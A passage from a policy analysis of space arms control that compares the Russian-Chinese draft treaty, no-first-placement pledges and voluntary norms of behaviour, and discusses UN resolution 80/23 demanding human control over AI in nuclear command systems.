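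Treaty supporters also find the language of voluntary rules too vague. In *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*, West (2024) recorded their objections at a UN group that met in 2023 to discuss "responsible behaviour" in space. China called the distinction between responsible and irresponsible conduct a political tool. Venezuela found the idea subjective, and India had similar concerns. They worry about who would judge. The United States, for example, might call it responsible for an American satellite to approach and inspect another country's satellite, but irresponsible for a Chinese satellite to do the same.

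Supporters of binding treaties think voluntary rules favour states that are already ahead. In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, but it had already shown that it could hit a satellite. A country still developing such a missile would give up more by making the same pledge. Binding law can be just as unequal, though. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other parties to acquire them, which is why India has always refused to join.

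Some states also fear that rules of behaviour in space will legitimise whatever they do not forbid. Venezuela said that "vague, non-legal notions" of responsible behaviour could legitimise warfare there. Russia and China objected on similar grounds to discussing how international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies in space. The Netherlands replied that this law makes war neither more nor less likely. Treaties can have the same effect. Because Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty names only weapons of mass destruction, governments can argue that it permits everything else.

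### The Russian-Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China introduced a draft treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in 2008 and revised it in June 2014. Much depends on how the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2014) defines its terms:

- A "weapon in outer space" is any space object, or part of one, that somebody has produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects in space, in the atmosphere or on the ground, or to harm people or the natural systems they depend on. It may use "any principles of physics", so a laser or a jammer in orbit would count.
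- An object is "placed" in space if it circles the Earth at least once, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or stays in space permanently. This would include a warhead that enters orbit and comes down before completing a circuit, a technique that the Soviet Union developed in the 1960s.
- "Use of force" is any action intended to damage a space object that belongs to another state. A "threat of force" is a clear statement that a state intends to do so.

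The parties would promise not to place weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against one another's space objects. They would also promise not to help or encourage anyone else to act against the treaty's purpose. The draft preserves the right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

The ban on placing weapons in orbit would do the most to protect early-warning satellites. Many of these, including most of the American ones, are in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. A missile launched from the ground would take hours to reach them, and the country under attack might see it coming, whereas a weapon already stationed nearby could strike within minutes. If neither side had such weapons in orbit, leaders in a crisis would have less reason to fear suddenly losing their warning of a nuclear attack.

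The draft would also ban missile interceptors in orbit, since their purpose is to destroy other objects. Russia and China have long feared that American missile defences could stop the few missiles they would have left after an American first strike. That fear gives a country a reason to build more missiles, which weakens strategic stability. Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence programme, has made the issue more pressing. In a joint statement to the First Committee in October 2026, Russia and Belarus singled out the programme and said that it includes interceptors in space, according to Fakti.bg's *Missile race! Russia and Belarus reject weapons in space*. An American official might answer that the draft would forbid a defence against nuclear missiles without restricting the missiles themselves.

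The ban on force would have less effect in a war, because a state that attacked an early-warning satellite could claim self-defence, and both sides probably would. China could make that claim in the satellite scenario described earlier.

The draft would also probably allow a jammer on the ground to cut off a satellite's signal for an hour. It counts an action as force only if the intention is to "damage" a satellite. Its definition of a weapon does include objects meant to "disrupt" one, but only if they are in orbit. During that hour, the victim's leaders could be as blind as if the satellite had been destroyed. The 2008 version treated temporary disruption as a use of force.

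The table compares what the existing treaty, the draft and the pledge discussed below would do about five acts that could affect nuclear forces.

| Act | Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | Draft treaty (2014) | No first placement pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit | Forbids it | Forbids it | Rules it out unless another state goes first |
| Putting a conventional weapon or interceptor in orbit | Allows it | Forbids it | Rules it out unless another state goes first |
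| Building or testing an anti-satellite missile on the ground | Allows it | Allows it, unless the test damages another party's satellite | Allows it |
| Firing that missile at an early-warning satellite | Does not address it | Forbids it, except in self-defence | Does not address it |
| Jamming the satellite from the ground | Does not address it | Probably allows it | Does not address it |

The draft has no verification system, though its parties would "recognize the need" for one, which "may form the subject of an additional protocol". A state that suspects a violation can ask the accused state for an explanation and then for consultations. If these fail, it can take its evidence to the treaty's executive organisation, which may call a meeting of the parties to decide whether a violation has occurred. An unresolved case can go to the General Assembly or the Security Council, neither of which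 can force a permanent member to comply.

The treaty would enter into force once 20 states had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This would protect Russia and China from being bound while the United States is not, but it would also let the United States keep the treaty from taking effect.

### Objections and replies

The United States gave a preliminary response on the day Russia and China presented the revised draft (Gandenberger, *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space*, 2014). The United States and its allies have opposed the text ever since. Apart from the lack of verification, they object most to its omission of ground-based anti-satellite missiles. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* (2014) made the same criticism. China, Russia and the United States have all shown that they can destroy a satellite with such a missile,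 and the draft would let all three keep building them.

Russia and China have replied that a separate ban on ground-based anti-satellite missiles is unnecessary, because the draft forbids the use of force against satellites from anywhere, including the ground. They read the text correctly, but their reply weakens their wider case. They want to ban weapons in orbit because they do not trust promises not to use them, yet they ask other states to accept a promise, although a binding one, not to use missiles on the ground. The lack of a ban on these missiles matters most for satellites in low orbits, which a missile can reach in minutes.

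The draft treaty's definition of a weapon causes more trouble, because it depends on what an object was built or converted to do, which outsiders can seldom see. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite and repair it with a robotic arm could also break off its antenna. China, Russia and the United States probably all have spacecraft capable of such close approaches, according to the Arms Control Association. A treaty can define weapons by their purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for toxic chemicals, but that convention has inspectors who can visit factories, and the draft treaty has nothing similar.

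The definition also leaves out satellites that help forces on the ground to attack. In September 2026 CNN reported that Russia had used satellites to provide intelligence to Iran before an Iranian missile attack in March that wounded 12 Americans at a base in Saudi Arabia. The head of the US Space Force, General Douglas Schiess, has said that American orbital weapons can defend against "space-enabled attacks". Under the draft, Russia could keep its satellites, while the United States would have to give up its orbital weapons and could attack the satellites only in self-defence. American commanders therefore have reason to dislike the draft. Supporters of the treaty can answer that entanglement makes attacking these satellites dangerous, because some may also serve nuclear forces.

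Russia has since proposed wider obligations. At the 2023 meeting that West describes, it suggested that states promise not to create, test or deploy weapons in space for any purpose, including missile defence, and not to disrupt other states' space objects or change their course. A rule against disruption would close the gap on jamming. It would also restrict Russia's own forces, which have used jamming heavily in Ukraine. This may explain why some Western diplomats doubt that Russia expects anyone to accept the proposal.

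### The pledge not to be first

While the treaty is stalled, Russia has promoted a simpler promise not to be the first to place weapons in space. The UN General Assembly's *No first placement of weapons in outer space* (2025) lists 37 states that have made it, including Russia, Pakistan, Brazil and Indonesia. China and India are not on the list, although China co-wrote the draft treaty and spoke in favour of the resolution.

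The pledge is itself voluntary and has the weaknesses its supporters see in other voluntary commitments. It does not define a weapon or include a way to check compliance. The resolution only encourages states to "consider the possibility of upholding, as appropriate, a political commitment". Its supporters see no contradiction, because they present the pledge as a temporary measure until a treaty exists.

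The pledge's wording has become a bigger problem. A promise not to be the first to place weapons in orbit no longer restrains anyone once another state has done so, and the United States has now said that it has weapons there. Russia could deploy its own and say that it had kept its promise. The pledge might still slow an arms race if governments treated it as a promise not to deploy at all, but they did not agree to that. It therefore offers little for nuclear stability. It would never have protected early-warning satellites from ground-based missiles, and it gives a government no reason to hold back if it believes its rival has already put weapons near those satellites.

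### A convention on information security

Russia makes the same argument about computer networks. It published a draft convention on international information security in 2011. In 2023, together with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, it submitted an updated outline to the United Nations. The outline would turn principles such as respect for sovereignty, non-interference and the non-use of force into binding duties in this field. Russia argues that states are free to ignore the voluntary cyber norms of 2015.

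Western governments answer that international law already applies to cyber operations. They also object that Russia uses "information security" to cover what people publish as well as the safety of networks, so a convention could help governments justify censorship.

A binding ban on sabotaging other states' essential networks would also cover nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and breaking it would be a clearer wrong than ignoring a norm. But it would not address espionage, which can also cause alarm in a crisis. International law does not generally forbid spying, and the nuclear-armed states have strong reasons to continue it. To reduce this danger, a convention would have to ban every kind of intrusion into NC3 systems, including spying.

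Defining a weapon would be even harder in cyberspace than in space, because spies and saboteurs can use the same access, and a state can copy or delete malicious code in seconds. The outline is also far less developed than the draft space treaty, which has articles that other governments can criticise line by line.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

India restated its position in the First Committee on 20 October 2026. Sudha Murthy, a member of India's parliament, said her government prefers a universally acceptable, verifiable and legally binding agreement, which states should negotiate at the Conference on Disarmament. News India Times (2026) reported that India regards the Russian-Chinese draft as a constructive basis for discussion. Murthy welcomed transparency and confidence-building measures but said they could "complement, but not substitute" a binding agreement. She also warned against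 focusing on some threats while neglecting others.

India is thus closer to Russia and China on the form of an agreement than on its content. It wants verification and universal acceptance, which the draft lacks. India has opposed talks on voluntary rules for some years. United Nations records show that in 2021 it joined China and Russia in a committee vote against the mandate of the UN group on responsible behaviour, which passed by 147 votes to 9.

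Russia repeated its call the day after Murthy spoke. Konstantin Vorontsov, a senior arms control official, urged states to adopt national and international legal obligations not to place weapons of any kind in space or use force against or with space objects (RIA Novosti, *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе*, 2026).

On 24 November, Iran, China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba made a joint statement in Geneva to the open-ended working group on an arms race in outer space. According to the Tehran Times' *Iran, China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba condemn any move to weaponize*, they called the American acknowledgement a dangerous step and asked for negotiations on a binding agreement that states could verify multilaterally. They proposed the draft treaty and a report that a group of governmental experts adopted by consensus in 2024 as starting points. The report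 may be more useful because experts from both camps have already agreed to it.

The General Assembly's December 2025 votes give a broader picture. The figures come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of an arms race in outer space | 177 | 2 | 1 |
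| Transparency and confidence-building measures | 173 | 3 | 1 |
| Norms of responsible behaviour | 168 | 6 | 2 |
| No first placement of weapons | 123 | 52 | 5 |
| Further practical measures against an arms race | 121 | 50 | 7 |

The resolution on no first placement also urges an early start to work on the draft treaty, so its 123 votes in favour are a fair measure of support for the Russian-Chinese approach. This is a clear majority, but the 52 opponents include the United States and most of its allies. Some of the opposition may be to the wording. One paragraph includes the phrase "community of shared future for humankind", a slogan of Chinese foreign policy, and 51 states voted against that paragraph in a separate vote.

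Most states that want a treaty do not reject voluntary rules. At least 98 of the UN's 193 members must have voted both for no first placement of weapons in space and for norms of responsible behaviour. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt argued in 2023 that norms were essential to reaching a binding agreement. Only a small group of governments treats treaties and norms as rivals, but it includes Russia and China, and a treaty on space weapons would achieve little without them.

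The treaty's supporters have also chosen to negotiate at the Conference on Disarmament, where their main opponent, the United States, can block the start of talks. If talks did begin, it could block the text or decline to ratify whatever was agreed. Russia and China accept this because a ban that did not bind the United States would be of little use to them. To succeed, they would have to offer Washington something it wants, and limits on their own ground-based missiles would be an obvious candidate.

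## The case for voluntary rules of behaviour

The United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Canada want states to agree first on which acts in space are irresponsible, such as blowing up a satellite or flying close to another country's without warning, rather than start with limits on what they put in space. A treaty could come later. The Biden administration shared this view, and the first Trump administration co-sponsored the UN resolution that began the process.

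### Why start with acts

Almost any satellite can be used as a weapon, because one that can change its orbit can ram another and one with a strong enough transmitter can jam another's signals. A ban on objects would therefore either cover much ordinary equipment or, like the Russian-Chinese draft treaty, depend on what each object is for. The draft does define a space weapon, but the definition is hard to apply without knowing an object's purpose. France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained to the First Committee in November 2025 that the draft has no such definition, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025).

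Actions in space are easier to observe than the purpose of a technology. Radars can track debris from a destroyed satellite for years, and can follow a spacecraft as it approaches another. Governments can object to the manoeuvre without first agreeing on what the spacecraft was built to do.

The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Remarks for WG on “Disruptive Technologies and their Implications for Conflict”* (2025) describes how Western governments present voluntary measures as a faster and more practical first stage, with a legal instrument to follow. Another advantage is that rules about behaviour can cover missiles and jammers on the ground as well as weapons in orbit.

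The main benefit for nuclear stability would be fewer misread signals. If states routinely announced close approaches, an unannounced spacecraft beside an early-warning satellite would stand out, and the satellite's owner could ask about it at once. Without that custom, officials must guess whether they are watching a routine inspection or preparation for an attack. A rule could prevent some false alarms in the tense weeks before a war, though it would not stop a government that had decided to attack. This benefit is plausible but untested.

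Rules about behaviour can be legally binding. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement on incidents at sea that required their warships to keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks. It did not limit the number or type of ships. Governments could write a similar treaty for space, so supporters of voluntary rules and supporters of binding treaties disagree partly about what to do first.

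### The British resolution and the test moratorium

The United Kingdom launched its draft resolution in August 2020. According to SatNews' *UK Pushing For Responsible Behavior In Space* (2020), the UK wanted a worldwide discussion of what counts as responsible behaviour in space, because crowded orbits were making accidents and miscalculations more likely. The 22 sponsors listed in the United Nations' *Reducing space threats through norms, rules and principles of responsible behaviours* included the United States, Japan, France and Germany, but also Chile, Malawi and Sierra Leone. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 164 votes to 12 and invited states to submit their views. A year later it set up an open-ended working group (OEWG) to discuss them.

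In November 2021, while the Assembly was still considering the resolution to create that group, Russia fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites. The explosion produced more than 1,500 trackable fragments and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter, Payload reported.

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up at their targets without first entering orbit. This narrow pledge still allows the United States to build such missiles, test them against an empty point in space, develop orbital weapons, and shoot down an enemy's satellite in a war.

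The pledge also required Washington to give up little. It confirmed what had been implicit policy since 2008, when the United States last destroyed a satellite with a missile, said the Secure World Foundation, an American group that works on space security, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* explains that the Department of Defense strongly supported the pledge because debris endangers its own satellites.

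In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained. A senior American official said that many developing countries that are often sceptical of US proposals had backed the text in committee, according to Breaking Defense's *UN committee endorses US call for moratorium on destructive ASAT missile tests*.

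Far fewer states have made the pledge themselves. The Secure World Foundation counts 38, including the United States, and the European Union says all 27 of its members are among them. Four countries have destroyed a satellite with a missile: China, India, Russia and the United States. Of these, only the United States has joined the moratorium, so most of the states that have given up these tests had no means of carrying one out.

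The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that a ban on tests that create debris would serve every country active in space. If the tests bring so little benefit, Russia and China should lose little by giving them up, but a ban would also do little to restrain them, because a state can learn most of what it needs from a deliberate near miss. The moratorium protects satellites from debris but gives early-warning satellites almost no protection from attack.

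### The working group of 2022 and 2023

The OEWG on reducing space threats held four sessions, chaired by Hellmut Lagos of Chile. It discussed existing law, then threats, then possible rules, and finally a report. More than 70 states took part.

West found that views were converging on several points by the third session. Many states wanted to avoid deliberately creating debris and wanted rules for notifying and consulting others before approaching a foreign satellite. They recognised that jamming and other interference can do harm without touching a satellite, and they wanted to protect the satellites that civilians depend on. Even Russia and China accepted that international humanitarian law applies in space.

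States did not agree on every remedy. China argued that destructive missile tests were not a major source of debris and that a different UN committee, on peaceful uses of space, should deal with them. That committee does not discuss military activities.

The revised draft report described threatening acts as deliberate acts, without consent, intended to interfere with, disrupt, damage or destroy another state's space systems. This is broad enough to include jamming, which the draft treaty would probably allow from the ground. The draft report also listed conduct that other states could find threatening, including placing weapons in space and declaring space a "warfighting domain". States that favoured a treaty had raised such concerns for years. The United States had long opposed the pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, but it offered to let the report mention it.

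The final session opened on 28 August 2023. After three days of closed-door talks, Lagos decided that he still could not reconcile the two sides and proposed a purely procedural report, which would record little more than that the meetings had taken place. Russia, China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela opposed even that. West calls this outcome unprecedented. Lagos published a summary in his own name, and Russia insisted that the summary should have no status in later UN work.

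Lagos later told the First Committee that the states blocking consensus would not accept any mention of norms of responsible behaviour. The Assembly had asked the group to recommend such norms as part of its mandate, so better drafting was unlikely to have saved the report. Russia, which opposed the norms, gave much the same explanation and called the flaws in the concept "fatal".

West nevertheless considers the process a success, because states came to understand one another's fears better and worked together across regions. At the end, a broad group of 39 states, including Brazil, Nigeria, the Philippines and most Western European countries, issued a joint statement supporting norms. None of them has ever destroyed a satellite. Of the four countries that have, only the United States backed the group's approach, in a separate statement.

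The group also did little specific to nuclear weapons. None of the nine headings in the draft's recommendations mentioned early-warning satellites or nuclear communications, and the heading on critical services was mainly about civilians.

In 2023 the United Kingdom obtained a new working group on behaviour, and Russia obtained one on a treaty. A year later the First Committee voted 168 to 2 to replace both with the single group that now meets in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. Russia and Nicaragua cast the two votes against.

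The merged group has kept the discussion going but settled little. After its July 2025 session, West and a co-author described "cautious progress" and silence on important threats. In July 2026 the Philippines argued for self-restraint in activities that could cause interference, according to its space agency (PhilSA, 2026). At the same session, the Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) proposed voluntary measures under which states would give notice of launches and manoeuvres where possible, refrain from close approaches without the other side's agreement, and not deliberately create large amounts of debris.

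### Four acts compared

The table compares a ban on placing weapons in space with the kind of rules of behaviour that states and experts have proposed. The last column shows what applies now.

| Act | Ban on placement | Rule of behaviour | In place today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying a satellite in a missile test from the ground | Does not forbid it | Forbids it | Pledges by 38 states |
| Flying close to an early-warning satellite without notice | Forbids it only if the spacecraft counts as a weapon | Forbids it | No specific rule |
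| Jamming a nuclear communications satellite from the ground | Does not forbid it | Forbids it, if the rule covers military satellites | Radio rules with a military exception |
| Putting a nuclear device in orbit | Forbids it | Does not forbid it unless the rule also covers placement | Outer Space Treaty, Article IV |

A ban on placing weapons in space does not cover missiles based on the ground. The Russian-Chinese draft treaty separately bans the use of force, but a state that destroys its own satellite in a test has not used force against another state. In October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) went further and called for a comprehensive ban on "space strike weapons" designed to destroy objects in space. This might cover ground-based missiles, depending on how states defined the term. A rule against destructive tests is simpler and already exists as a pledge.

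A behavioural rule would do most for nuclear stability when one spacecraft closely approaches another, because the satellite's owner may not be able to tell an inspection from an attack. Under a rule requiring notice and consent, the owner would only have to show that the spacecraft came close without permission, whereas under a ban on placing weapons in space it would have to show that the spacecraft was a weapon. Such a rule would also bind its Western supporters. The United States operates inspection satellites in the same high orbit as its early-warning satellites, and it generally does not announce their approaches to foreign spacecraft. It might accept a rule requiring only notice more easily than one requiring consent, which would give Russia and China a veto over inspections.

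A ban on placement would stop jammers in orbit but not those on the ground. International radio rules already forbid harmful interference, but they leave states largely free in their use of military radio equipment. A new rule could close this gap if it explicitly covered military satellites, but most proposals so far would protect civilian and humanitarian services instead. Such proposals might protect a satellite that carries both civilian and nuclear traffic, but not one built only for nuclear orders. Armies are unlikely to accept a general ban, because jamming an enemy's communications is a routine part of war and, unlike a missile strike, does no damage after it stops. A narrower promise not to jam nuclear links would restrict them less.

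For nuclear weapons in orbit, a ban on placement is clearly better than a rule about behaviour. Such a weapon may look and behave like any other satellite until someone sets it off, and by then a behavioural rule is useless. Supporters of behavioural rules accept this in practice, since they rely on the ban in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty and do not propose to replace it. Russia vetoed the American and Japanese resolution on that ban in April 2024, then proposed a resolution of its own against all weapons in space "for all time", which also failed (WYSO, *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons*, 2026).

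A government worried about nuclear escalation has reason to want limits on both behaviour and capabilities. At the OEWG, Brazil proposed a ban on all destructive anti-satellite tests that would combine the test moratorium with the pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space. It noted that most arms control agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, cover both behaviour and capabilities.

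### Objections to voluntary rules

Cuba complains that voluntary rules dilute the priority of a binding treaty. The United Kingdom has argued that non-binding instruments can over time become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty because they follow a practice consistently and believe that they are legally obliged to. This could happen, but probably not soon. States that describe their test pledge as voluntary are not claiming a legal duty, and a state that objects to a custom from the start, as Russia and China have, can usually avoid being bound by it.

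A practical argument for voluntary rules is that they make bad conduct easier to criticise. If a state breaks an agreed norm, others can protest without first proving a breach of law. In its 2024 text, the First Committee also encouraged states to consider how to monitor such norms and how the norms might contribute to binding agreements.

Another objection is that states which had already carried out destructive anti-satellite missile tests wrote the rule against them. This is true of the United States, but the United Kingdom, which drafted the wider approach, has never destroyed a satellite. The objection also does not explain the positions of China, Russia and India, which have all carried out successful tests. It is strongest for a country still developing such a missile, but that country would also benefit from the rule, since debris threatens everyone's satellites. The broad vote in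 2022 suggests that most developing countries considered this a fair exchange.

Pakistan's criticism is harder to answer. Pakistan accepts that voluntary and binding measures can support each other, and it abstained on the British text in 2025. But it objected to an "exclusive focus on behaviours" that ignores what states are building to fight wars in space. A country could follow every proposed rule until a war began, then use an arsenal that none of the rules had limited. Its rivals would know this and build their own. Behavioural rules can reduce tension in peacetime, but they do not remove the fear of a sudden attack on early-warning satellites.

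Harris made the American pledge in a speech, and a later president could end it the same way. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, from October 2026, notes that American restraint on destroying satellites has never been written into statute. Congress could make it law without waiting for Russia or China. Until then, the restraint rests mainly on self-interest, which held for 14 years before the pledge. That makes it more durable than its legal status suggests, but only as long as Washington thinks debris would hurt the United States more than its enemies.

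### American policy since 2025

The second Trump administration still prefers voluntary measures to a treaty. On 24 October 2025 the United States (2025) told the First Committee that states "must develop non-binding measures" and called the Russian resolutions on binding instruments unverifiable and hypocritical. Eleven days later it joined France and the United Kingdom in stating that responsible behaviour should be the means of preventing conflict in space.

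The administration's support is vaguer than its predecessor's, however. The October statement referred to best practices that would not constrain "innovation and freedom to operate in outer space", but did not mention the test moratorium or use the phrase "responsible behaviour". The administration does not appear to have withdrawn the pledge, but it no longer campaigns for the pledge as the Biden administration did.

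American votes in 2025 were also mixed. The United States says it wants transparency and confidence-building measures, but it was one of only three countries to oppose the resolution on them, because the text referred to the Russian-Chinese draft treaty. It raised no objection to the British text, which the committee approved by 165 votes to 7. Accepting that text required little, since it only kept the subject on the agenda for 2026. The United States has also stayed in the Geneva talks, where its mission held an invitation-only briefing on the working group in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Briefing on OEWG PAROS by the U.S. Mission* (2026).

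The United States did not break any rule of behaviour it has accepted when it announced its weapons in orbit that September. A Space Force spokesperson said commanders could use the weapons for attack as well as defence. But Meink, the Air Force secretary, told reporters that discussing specifics would weaken deterrence, according to the Hindustan Times' *US says it has weapons in orbit*. Ten months earlier, the United States, France and the United Kingdom had told the First Committee that any serious approach to space security must emphasise transparency.

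## The case for demands by states without nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed governments lead both sides of the debate about space. Mexico, Austria, Kazakhstan and other parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) have no nuclear weapons but would suffer if anyone used them. They believe this entitles them to set terms for how other governments control these weapons, and that limits on technology must never replace disarmament. In December 2025 they persuaded the UN General Assembly to adopt such terms for AI.

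### Why they claim a say

States without nuclear weapons base their demands mainly on the harm these weapons can do. The TPNW parties declared in New York in March 2025 that nuclear weapons threaten the security, and ultimately the existence, of every state, whether it owns them, relies on them for deterrence or opposes them (MeteoWeb, *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi*, 2025). Some of these parties have already been harmed. Kazakhstan, which chaired the meeting, endured more than 450 nuclear tests when it was part of the Soviet Union, and its government says this is why it is committed to disarmament (The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York*, 2025).

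States without nuclear weapons also appeal to the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most countries gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate on disarmament. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Zimbabwe said that those five should therefore account for their progress to the entire international community. This argument does not apply to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never made the promise.

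Pakistan objects to the argument from harm, and told the UN First Committee in October 2025 that a purely humanitarian approach trivialises the security concerns of states that rely on nuclear weapons to deter attack (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). If nuclear deterrence prevents large wars, countries without nuclear weapons benefit too, and demands that weaken it could leave them worse off. Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) reply that deterrence depends on maintaining a risk that threatens everyone's survival.

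The case for human control over AI does not depend on the dispute over deterrence, which nobody can settle by experiment. A government that believes in it has as much reason as critics of deterrence to prevent a launch caused by faulty software, though one that wanted a machine to retaliate after its leaders were dead might disagree. AI was therefore a promising subject on which to seek support from both sides.

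The demand was also awkward, because asking governments to control their nuclear weapons properly may suggest that well-controlled weapons are acceptable. Equatorial Guinea told the committee that there are no responsible or acceptable nuclear weapons. New Zealand disliked the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" in a Japanese draft because it implied that some nuclear rhetoric is responsible. Zimbabwe said that its vote for the AI resolution did not give permission to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

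The TPNW does little to address this problem. The treaty text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires parties to designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination of nuclear-weapons programmes. But it has no rules for running NC3 systems before elimination, since a state without nuclear weapons needs none. The treaty's supporters instead took the matter to the General Assembly, where they could put a text to a vote of all UN members.

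### What resolution 80/23 contains

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025. It submitted a draft that October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, all TPNW parties. The United Nations' catalogue entry for the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists ten more countries that later became sponsors, including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia and Ireland. Klare calls the result the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

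The preamble to the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. It then recalls a document that the Assembly adopted by consensus in 1978, under which "all States" should consider proposals for preventing nuclear war. This helps the sponsors because governments with nuclear weapons accepted long ago that others have a part in the discussion. India and Pakistan still cite the 1978 document with approval.

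The next paragraph calls for urgent measures to reduce the risk of nuclear use but adds that these are "not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". The words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appear there and in three of the four operative paragraphs. After noting that states increasingly use AI for military purposes, the Assembly sets out two concerns:

- AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control, distort the information on which people decide and shorten the time they have to act. The Assembly considers this most serious at the stage of a decision to launch.
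- AI systems have technical limits. They can malfunction, intruders can exploit them, and they can produce "hallucinations" (false outputs that look plausible) or other misleading results. These could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use.

Both concerns match the dangers that specialists describe, but the drafting is imprecise. The text lists automation bias among the technical limits of AI systems and links it to training data and design. But automation bias is a bias in the people who use a system, and better training data would not eliminate it. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph. It said that malfunction and intrusion are risks of digital systems in general, and that the wording might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

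The preamble then notes the November 2024 statement by China and the United States about human control over nuclear use, and a similar policy of France and the United Kingdom. It urges other states to make explicit declarations like the Chinese-American one. It ends with the possible benefits of AI, nearly all of them for verifying disarmament.

In the four operative paragraphs, the Assembly:

1. demands that human control and oversight be kept over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI;
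2. urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to adopt and publish policies that affirm this control, put it into practice and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves;
3. stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings;
4. puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

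The demand in the first paragraph covers the whole command system, not only the decision to launch. However, the Assembly did not say what would count as control or oversight, or how anyone would verify them. Mexico stressed that the text created no new process and cost nothing, which made it easier to support but left no one responsible for following it up.

The second paragraph's call for published policies is more specific and could have more practical effect. If a state published its policy, other governments would know what it had ruled out, and its own parliament and press could hold it to that. But the Assembly weakened the request by asking states to report voluntarily and without harm to national security. It also addressed the request to "nuclear-weapon States", the NPT's term for only five of the nine nuclear-armed countries. India calls itself a nuclear-weapon state, but Israel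 does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons.

### How states voted and why

On 31 October 2025, the committee voted first on two paragraphs that some delegations wanted to consider separately, then on the whole text. The committee figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble paragraph on AI's technical limits | 94 | 8 | 47 |
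| Paragraph on the agenda for 2026 | 101 | 7 | 43 |
| Whole text, First Committee | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| Whole text, General Assembly, 1 December | 118 | 9 | 44 |

At least 43 of the 118 states that voted for the resolution in the Assembly were outside the TPNW, which then had at most 75 parties. Australia, Egypt, Iran and Switzerland were among the supporters. Requiring human control of nuclear weapons thus has wider support than banning them.

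None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it in the Assembly. The table gives each nuclear-armed state's vote there and the most relevant position it had taken, sometimes on a different text.

| State | Vote | Position |
|---|---|---|
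| China | Abstained | Nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions (on another text) |
| France | Against | Had already pledged human control, with the United Kingdom |
| India | Abstained | Humans should decide, but the subject needs more discussion and AI may improve NC3 |
| Israel | Against | Disarmament efforts must take account of security conditions (on the TPNW) |
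| North Korea | Against | No resolution may question its nuclear weapons (on other texts) |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Humans should decide, but the text ignores risks outside NC3 |
| Russia | Against | The text is premature, and nuclear-armed states should lead such talks |
| United Kingdom | Against | Had already pledged human control, with France |
| United States | Against | UN action on military AI could lead to central control of the technology (on a companion text) |

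The preamble cites pledges by four of these governments, but this did not win the sponsors their votes. China abstained and the other three voted against the resolution. The resolution went further than the pledges by covering whole command systems and calling for published policies.

Russia gave the fullest explanation for voting against. It argued that states cannot usefully separate AI in nuclear systems from the rest of strategic stability, and that they have not yet agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Without agreed definitions, it said, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. This is a fair criticism of the text, and some supporters shared part of it. Switzerland, for example, said that the resolution did not make clear what is specific about human control in the nuclear field or how follow-up work should proceed.

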